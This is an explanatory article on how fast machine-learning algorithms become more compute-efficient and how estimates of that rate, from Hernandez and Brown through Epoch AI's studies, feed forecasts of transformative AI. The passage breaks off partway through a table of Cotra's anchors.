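# Algorithmic efficiency progress in machine learning and its uncertainty in AI forecasts

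## How AI forecasts combine computing power and better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency progress is the fall, over time, in the amount of computation needed to train a machine-learning system to a given level of performance. It happens when someone finds a better network design, or a better procedure for adjusting the network's internal numbers, and others who know the method can then reach the same performance with less computation. Many forecasts of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution) depend on how fast this happens, because they estimate when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train such a system. Better algorithms bring that date forward even if nobody buys more chips. Estimates of the speed range from a halving of the necessary computation every two years or more to a halving every two months.

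### Compute, loss and efficiency

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) used to train a model. A chip running at 10^15 FLOPs per second performs about 9 × 10^19 in a day, and a thousand such chips perform about 9 × 10^24 in a hundred days.

Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is three OOM, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. This type of forecast multiplies many factors, and OOM make that easier because they can be added instead.

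Forecasters also need a numerical measure of performance, and for language models they usually use pretraining loss (or log-perplexity). It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training stages, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. If that probability rises to 1/6, the loss falls to about 1.79.

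A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. In a made-up example where the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, reducing it from 2.08 to 1.85. Reducing it by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase in compute. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how much compute an old method would have needed to reach a given loss, even if nobody trained the method at that size.

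Researchers need that backward calculation to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how little physical compute (the FLOP actually spent on training) a method needs to reach a given performance, relative to a stated older method. If the older method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss and the newer one needs 10^21, the newer one is ten times as efficient. This factor is specific to those two methods and that loss, and may well be different for another starting method or target.

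Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image-recognition algorithms had become about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. In orders of magnitude, this is 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9, with physical compute contributing about four fifths of the growth. Hernandez and Brown were unsure how well the 25-fold gain represented AI in general, and the same uncertainty applies to every estimate of this type. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is meaningful only relative to a chosen metric, as in "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss".

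Algorithmic progress can be measured as the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, or as the gain in performance at a fixed compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. Forecasters can put only the first directly into a compute forecast, because the second needs a scaling law to convert the performance gain into an equivalent reduction in compute.

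### The three-part forecast

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, gave the forecast a shape that many later ones have kept. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and posted the draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. It has three parts:

- a compute requirement, meaning the FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of a stated year (here 2020);
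- the growth of physical compute, as chips get cheaper and developers spend more;
- the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which shrinks the requirement year by year.

In the comments under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained that the model calculates the probability that someone can train the system in a given year as the probability that the compute required that year is less than the compute available.

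Cotra focused mostly on the requirement, estimating it through comparisons with biology. The low estimate was the computation a human brain performs over 32 years of life, about 10^24 FLOP, and the high estimate was that of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the resulting distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. By Cotra's estimate, the largest training run in a published paper at the time was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, at about 10^23 FLOP.

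Without the probabilities, the whole forecast fits on one line. Let G be the remaining gap in OOM between the largest training run today and the requirement with today's algorithms. Let c be the OOM that physical compute gains per year and a the OOM that algorithmic efficiency gains per year. After T years the training run has climbed by cT and the requirement has dropped by aT. They meet when the two movements together have used up the gap, so G = cT + aT, or

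T = G / (c + a)

In this example, the gap is invented and the rates are only realistic in size. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 FLOP and a transformative system would take 10^33, so G = 6. We use c = 0.6 because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets of notable models, and the base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.61. For algorithmic progress, we use a halving time of 8 months, meaning that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8 months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, quotes this figure for language models from earlier work. It is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year, or 0.45 OOM, so a = 0.45. Then T = 6 / 1.05, or about 5.7 years. Over that time, physical compute rises by 3.4 OOM to about 10^30.4 FLOP, and the requirement falls by 2.6 OOM to the same level.

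The same gap would take 10 years to close with no algorithmic progress and a little over 13 years with no growth in compute.

The combined rate of 1.05 OOM a year is close to the estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The paper multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both figures rely on the same few studies of past trends.

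The term c also combines the effects of cheaper hardware and higher spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes training as two conversions: hardware price performance turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency turns FLOP into performance. If the FLOP that a dollar buys double every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, cheaper hardware contributes only 0.12 of the 0.6 OOM a year. The other 0.48 has to come from spending, which would have to triple every year. Nobody can sustain that for very long, so a forecast that runs for decades needs a c that eventually falls. When c falls, the algorithmic term a accounts for a larger share of the total growth.

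### Converting between rates

Some researchers give halving times, some give yearly factors and some give OOM per year. All three describe the same thing. For a halving time of h months:

- halvings per year = 12 / h
- yearly factor = 2^(12/h)
- OOM per year = 0.301 × 12 / h, because one halving is 0.301 OOM

The halving time in months is 3.61 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. For a factor of 6, the logarithm is 0.78 and the halving time is about 4.6 months. The last column of the table applies each rate to the illustrative case, with G = 6 and c = 0.6.

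| Halving time | Yearly factor | OOM per year (a) | Years to close the gap (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 8.0 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 0.23 | 7.3 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 0.45 | 5.7 |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| 2 months | 64 | 1.81 | 2.5 |

The halving times in the table differ by a factor of twelve, but the dates differ by a factor of only about three, because growth in physical compute also closes the gap regardless of algorithmic progress. Over a longer period, this growth matters less than the number of years over which algorithmic gains accumulate. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, about 2050, is roughly thirty years after the draft. Over thirty years, with no ceiling on the gains, a halving every 24 months lowers the requirement by 4.5 OOM, while a halving every 8 months lowers it by 13.5. The difference of nine OOM is nearly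 half the width of Cotra's whole distribution for the requirement.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats c and a as constants that are independent of each other, but neither assumption is safe. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so the computing power that raises c may also produce a. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this link in its forecast of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. It also uses an algorithmic multiplier to convert training compute into effective compute, but the multiplier grows with the compute that developers devote to experiments. In the illustrative case, halving c to 0.3 while a stays the same increases T from 5.7 years to 8. If a also halves, T doubles to 11.4 years.

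A single multiplier also implies that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. In 2020, a commenter on Cotra's draft doubted this. The commenter thought most algorithmic improvement changes how quickly the required compute grows with the size of the problem, rather than making a program "10% faster" at every size. Cotra agreed that uncertainty about the form of these relationships was a big deal.

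Developers also need things besides compute, such as data and human feedback. Another reader of the draft argued that the framework can account for these. A forecaster who thinks data is the real bottleneck can greatly raise the compute requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend for data collection. This works formally, but *a* then no longer represents anything researchers have measured, so the forecaster has to guess its value.

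### The question raised in 2020

Cotra's draft report treated the computing requirement as a broad distribution. It treated algorithmic progress much more simply, as a steady decline in that requirement with a ceiling on the total gain. A commenter, abergal, questioned this simpler treatment and suggested that the right model might be "several independent processes all of which constrain progress". For that reason, abergal would probably use "some kind of broad distribution" for algorithmic efficiency too, but this was a quick reaction made before trying out the model.

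Cotra agreed that the proper technique would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and that this uncertainty would be "pretty wide". Cotra ranked this among the few most important directions for further research, along with narrowing down the size of a transformative model and understanding how long such a model must act before it gets useful feedback. In the reply, Cotra did not address the suggestion about independent processes.

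Several constraints on progress can make a forecast slower and, if anything, more certain. Suppose three independent processes each have an even chance of allowing fast progress, and progress is fast only if all three allow it. The chance of fast progress is then one in eight. The distribution becomes broad when the forecaster does not know how many constraints there are, how tight each one is, or whether researchers can work around them. Forecasters are probably in this position, but showing that takes a separate argument. A forecaster can also hold a broad distribution without any opinion about mechanisms, simply because the published estimates disagree.

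Abergal also did not name the processes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two candidates: a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. It finds plausible ways around both, including better algorithms that reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

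Forecasters can therefore choose the rate *a* in three ways. Under the steady-trend view, they extend one exponential rate from the past, perhaps up to a ceiling. Under the wide-distribution view, they assign probabilities to many rates and carry that spread through to the predicted date. Under the several-processes view, they model the inputs and activities that can each hold back progress, and derive the rate from them.

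## How the rate of algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers who estimate the rate *a* differ in which level of performance they hold fixed and how they estimate the results of training runs that nobody has done, such as a 2012 method at 2025 scale. Some retrain networks to reach an old performance target. Others fit an equation to hundreds of past models, infer the rate from benchmark scores, or start from what developers report and the prices they charge. The estimates range from a factor of about 1.7 per year to about 60, and much of that spread exists because the methods measure different things.

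### Retraining to an old target

Hernandez and Brown used the most direct method in their 2020 study at OpenAI. They trained later networks, mostly using open-source code, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, and counted the operations this took. AlexNet's five most probable labels included the right one for 79.1% of images on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

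AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. By OpenAI's figures, GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute in September 2014, ShuffleNet 21 times less in July 2017 and EfficientNet 44 times less in May 2019. The 25-fold gain for 2012 to 2018 comes from the same series. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months over the seven years, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

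The measurement is clean. The test stays the same throughout, and every figure comes from a training run that somebody carried out, so there is nothing to extrapolate. Its main weakness is how little it covers. Hernandez and Brown had only a handful of tasks, and the answers varied a lot:

- For ResNet-50, a stronger image network from 2015, the halving time was 17 months, close to AlexNet's.
- In English-to-French translation, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) beat an older system with 61 times less compute after three years. That is a halving about every six months.
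- AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached the level of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute after one year.
- OpenAI beat its own program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after three months. At a constant pace, this would be 625 times a year.

The Dota figure should not be extrapolated. Developers tend to spend heavily to reach a new capability and then find savings quickly, so measurements that start right after a breakthrough overstate the usual rate of progress. They also leave out the breakthrough itself. AlexNet was a big advance, but it contributes nothing to the measured gain in this series because the series starts with it.

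Forecasters also can't be sure that efficiency gains measured on small training runs will hold for much larger ones. EfficientNet matched AlexNet with about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than ten orders of magnitude higher, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Fitting an equation to past models

A regression avoids retraining models by using published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law with a time trend to image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, compared with the 1.7-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had found for the same field. They also estimated that better algorithms explained 25–70% of the improvement in performance, more physical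 compute 30–55% and more data 10–30%.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, ran 25 of the evaluations themselves, and kept 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the loss. The losses were measured on standard text collections, namely two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that no single paper would dominate.

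They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term with N is the error from having too small a model, and the term with D is the error from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate.

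This law has no date in it, so two models with the same N and D get the same predicted loss whether they come from 2013 or 2023. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which grow exponentially with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates that the regression estimates. Effective data is the amount of data that a method from the reference year would need to match a newer method's performance. If effective data doubles every 12 months, a 2020 model trained on 1 billion tokens has the same data term as a 2017 model trained on 8 billion. Effective model size works the same way, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters.

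The last step converts both into compute. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so physical compute is about 6 × N × D, and effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. If effective data doubles every 12 months and effective model size every 24, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. (These rates are invented. The regression could not reliably tell how much of the gain came from data and how much from model size, though the total was more stable.)

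Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by predicting the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in loss among those models. They omitted E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data and including it barely changed the result. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

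They also estimated how much compute the transformer saved. The first version of the paper put the saving at a factor of 7.2, and the later conference version put it at 9.6, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. To test whether the rate of progress had changed, they let it differ before and after a chosen year. A cutoff at the start of 2017 gave a pronounced speed-up, but other cutoffs gave only slight ones, and the data were too limited to rule out moderate changes.

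### Why one study has two intervals

The abstract of the first version, a preprint from March 2024, gives an interval of 5 to 14 months around the 8-month halving time. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, published later that year, gives 2 to 22 months. The two intervals correctly summarize different calculations by the researchers.

The narrow interval comes from the preferred equation alone, which gave an estimate of 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This interval accounts for noise in the data but assumes that the equation has the right form. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled the estimates from all the forms of the equation they compared, which gave a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. This wider interval also includes uncertainty about which form is right. In the same version, the preferred equation's estimate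 changed to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

The difference looks larger in yearly factors:

- 5 to 14 months is 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.
- 2 to 22 months is 64 to 1.5 times a year.

Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 cuts the fast end from 133 times a year to 64, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about it. They also label the wide interval as 90% in the abstract and 95% in the text, so its exact coverage is unclear. At the slow end, 1.5 times a year, better algorithms would contribute 0.16 OOM a year to a forecast, much less than the 0.6 from physical compute.

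### What the regression cannot separate

The method's main weakness is that compute and algorithms improved together. Researchers in 2023 had better methods than researchers in 2013 and also trained far larger models, so a regression cannot easily separate the two effects. The estimate depends on exceptions, such as small recent models, and on the form of the equation.

A halving every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues inferred the largest part of this gain from their equation. They never directly observed a gain of 10,000 times between any two models in their data, which they say is unsurprising because nobody in 2014 trained a model with as much compute as such a comparison would need.

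The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of the estimates. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference to the numbers.

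The regression also counts better training data as algorithmic progress. If a developer removes junk from a collection of web pages and the model then learns more from each token, effective data rises even though the learning procedure hasn't changed. The study covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it misses the later training stages that produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

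### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Pretraining loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks test such abilities more directly, but models score near the maximum within a year or two, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale.

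The method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s. The predicted score is σ(s × (C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model is predicted to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability was 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. This step uses no dates or compute figures.

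The second step brings in training compute F:

C = k × ln F + q

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and q is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), since the members of a family differ in compute but share algorithms and data. The average across the families was 0.168, which was then used to calculate q for every other model and track it over time. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

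By the same figures, the gain at a fixed compute budget is about 0.3 capability units a year. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so better recipes accounted for a little over half of the improvement and more compute for the rest.

The weak point in this method is k, which the researchers had to estimate from twelve models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in it produces a large error in the rate. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20× per year. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but could not find a good reason to exclude it. The full range runs from 1× per year, which means no progress, to 50× per year.

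The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. The figure of 6 tracks the most capable models, some of which got there simply by using more compute. When the researchers tracked the models with the highest q instead, the rate rose to about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), which estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The method doesn't need a scaling law. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on that index, Scher listed the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any model before them, and took the slope of a best-fit line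 through them as the rate.

Twelve scores had enough models to fit a line. The median slope was 1.21 OOM a year, or 16 times. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, with zero weight on the top three scores because each had only two record-setting models. That average was 1.76 OOM a year, or 57 times, which is equivalent to a halving every two months. It is the source of the 60 in the title.

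The weighted average of 57 times a year depends heavily on one trend line. That line, fitted at an index score of 45 to six models released between February and September 2025, has a slope of 4.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 30,000 times. Without it, the weighted average falls to 1.39 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times a year. The median of 16 times a year hardly changes, so it is the better summary of Scher's data.

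One commenter argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly made up for mediocre efficiency with enormous amounts of compute, so anybody could later beat them with much less. Scher removed both models and still got 44 times a year, with the median unchanged at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two of the commenter's other points are harder to answer. Developers of newer models may tune them more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer questions, so their low training compute understates the total compute the capability requires. After weighing the other evidence, Scher expected about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter disagreed more with Scher's method than with the rate, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year in the compute needed to reach one score.

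Annual rates extrapolated from short periods can be very misleading. In Epoch AI's survey, Ho mentions that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

### Why catch-up can outrun the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an earlier result. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements help the leading developers achieve a result for the first time. The two can differ a great deal, and only catch-up progress is easy to observe, because measuring frontier progress requires knowing how training runs that nobody did would have turned out.

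Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train a smaller model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation and can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute.

DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, so BERT had to be trained first. If BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took another 3, first reaching that level of performance still took 100. Studies normally count only the final model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain even though it depends on a model trained with the full 100 units. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes distilled models for this reason. Including them gave a factor of about 5 a year instead of 6, so distillation does not seem to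 explain the result. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, and some models in the sample may have benefited from it unnoticed.

The formula for the date of transformative AI should use the frontier rate, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system that others could copy. In the illustrative case with a gap of 6 OOM, a frontier rate of 6 times a year closes the gap in about 4.4 years. Using the catch-up rate of 57 times a year would wrongly shorten this to 2.5 years.

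Catch-up is the right quantity for a government that monitors training runs above some compute threshold and wants to know how soon people will be able to reproduce a dangerous capability below it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. That range combines frontier and catch-up estimates, and the upper part is more relevant for such a government.

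Better data helps both leaders and followers. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two models have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to believe that design alone could explain such a large gain. Ho thinks most of the gain came from data. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often AI-generated text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data.

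A small project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to running the hardware more efficiently and 8 to better data. On these guesses, everything except hardware prices reduced the training cost by a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year, with learning algorithms alone contributing only about 1.26 per year. Byrnes stresses that the split is only a plausibility check, and it concerns a model that was already small by 2020.

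### What developers report and charge

Leading developers have seen training methods that outsiders have not, so their estimates deserve some attention. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year". He describes progress as a stream of "compute multipliers", most of them small (about 1.2 times), some medium (about 2 times) and a few very large (about 10 times). Two medium multipliers or about eight small ones a year would give a factor of 4.

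Amodei started from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, whose halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a rate of 1.68 times a year. The increase from 1.68 to 4 times a year is Amodei's judgement, and he gives no data, fixed target or error range for it.

The figure may also include gains that are not strictly algorithmic efficiency. Amodei mentions better use of the hardware, which lets a chip perform more operations per second but does not reduce the number of operations needed. Byrnes worries that such gains could be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, so the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back up to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider who estimates its compute from the number of chips and a normal 60% utilisation has already counted that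 gain. Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models, and nobody outside Anthropic can check which gains Amodei meant. Anthropic has also published a figure of 3 times a year for improvements after pretraining, but described it as an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

Prices are at least public. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast it gets cheaper to use a model of a given quality. They collected archived prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark. This gave them the price of running the whole test, which matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use a great many tokens. They then fitted

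ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes in the score are harder to achieve. β₂ is the yearly change in the price at a constant score. In their main analysis, they kept only models that offered something new: no earlier model was both better and cheaper.

For these models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and software engineering. Part of this fall did not come from algorithms, because chips became cheaper and sellers may have cut their margins. To exclude changes in margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year, and they interpret this as algorithmic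 progress.

The main weakness of this measure for a compute forecast is that it tracks the cost of running a model, while the forecast depends on the cost of training one. The rate also varies widely around the average. Before the corrections, the price of achieving the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price for the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7.

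### The estimates side by side

The intervals in the table are the ones the researchers published, converted into yearly factors where necessary.

| Estimate | Domain | Period | Fixed quantity | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, images | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, images | Up to 2022 | Image-recognition performance | 2.5 | 9 months |
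| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, language | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.8 (1.5–64) | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, language, no distilled models | Up to 2025 | Capability score | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher | Training, language, catch-up | 2023–2025 | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 3 or 2 months |
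| Amodei | Training at a leading developer | 2025 | Results on tasks such as coding | 4 | 6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score, adjusted for hardware prices | 3 | 7.6 months |

The first three rows describe image networks and the early growth of language models, and none of them covers the training methods that developers have relied on since late 2024. They are still influential, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

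The newer training estimates are higher, but they use benchmark scores instead of loss and cover a later period. Either change could have raised the figure, so the increase is not in itself evidence of a speed-up. Ho's best guess in February 2026, counting all stages of training and improvements in data, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Why agreement near 3 times a year is weak confirmation

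Byrnes argues that three similar estimates of algorithmic progress do not support one another, because they are about different things. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a certain loss falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of using a model falls by a factor of 3 a year, and Amodei guessed that a developer's overall savings in training amount to a factor of 4 a year.

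Similar estimates of how fast training and running costs fall confirm each other only if the two costs should fall at the same rate. Nobody has shown that they should, and there is some reason to think they should not. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the compute for running a model is proportional to its size, while training compute grows with the square of its size, since larger models are also trained on more data. Suppose better algorithms cut the training compute for a given performance by a factor of 3, and developers shrink the model and its data in equal proportion. The model's size and running cost then fall by only the square root of 3, or about 1.7. A threefold fall in running costs would need another cause to contribute the remaining factor of 1.7. Byrnes proposes distillation, which transfers the abilities of ever better large models to small, cheap ones. If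 that is right, the threefold falls in training and running costs have largely different causes.

However, the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can fall at similar rates. OpenAI's 2020 study found that the compute needed to run a network with AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months, while training compute halved every 16 months. But this result comes from one image-recognition task and is weak evidence about a period in which developers routinely distil large language models.

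Each figure near 3 also depends on choices that researchers could easily have made differently. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation gives 2.7 times a year in the preprint and 3.9 in the conference version. The price trend varies from 1.7 to 31 depending on the score. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the estimate also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, roughly half the figure that Gundlach's group derived from prices.

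Comparing Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 with the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 comes closest to a real cross-check, because both concern training compute and neither relies on a developer's claims. However, the estimates differ in target and period, and the two groups share researchers. Their intervals, 1.5 to 64 and 1 to 50, overlap almost completely, so the two results are compatible with each other and with nearly every other figure in the table.

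Some later work nevertheless uses estimates of one quantity for another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips. The model's compute is used to run the automated researchers, but its rate of efficiency progress is based partly on Ho and colleagues and on Erdil and Besiroglu, who studied training. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

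## The case for a single steady rate

The simplest way to forecast algorithmic efficiency is to measure how fast it grew in the past and assume that rate will continue. There is a statistical reason to expect this to work. Suppose each innovation cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.2, and innovations arrive independently, averaging six a year. Efficiency then grows about threefold a year. One year may bring four innovations and another eight, so a single year's gain, measured in orders of magnitude, typically differs from the average by about 40%. Over ten years the typical deviation shrinks to 13%, because good and bad years offset each other, so a forecaster can estimate the decade's progress without knowing which innovations will come.

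Some very long series do seem to fit a steady rate. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* cites commercial programs for mixed integer problems, which are optimisation problems where some of the answers have to be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time these programs took to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, which compounds to a speed-up of nearly 700,000 times. The report also cites Grace's 2013 study of progress in six areas of computing, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarised as a halving every 13 to 36 months.

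Trends that last for decades are unlikely to be luck, but forecasters still have to decide which rate to use, and the choice between 13 and 36 months makes a large difference in a long forecast.

A single rate is also easy to see and dispute. Anyone who thinks efficiency triples every year can change one input in Cotra's model and get the new date. One reviewer of the draft valued this so much that they wanted everyone to derive their timelines from variations on the model instead of averaging its output with that of unrelated methods. A model with many interacting constraints is harder to correct because a critic has to understand the interactions before knowing which constraint to change.

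### Cotra's rates and ceilings

Cotra estimated the compute requirement through six comparisons, called anchors, and gave each one its own halving time and a ceiling on how far better algorithms could ever reduce the requirement from its 2020 level. The table combines these assumptions with the weights from Epoch AI's summary of the model.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Ceiling on gains |
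|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOM |
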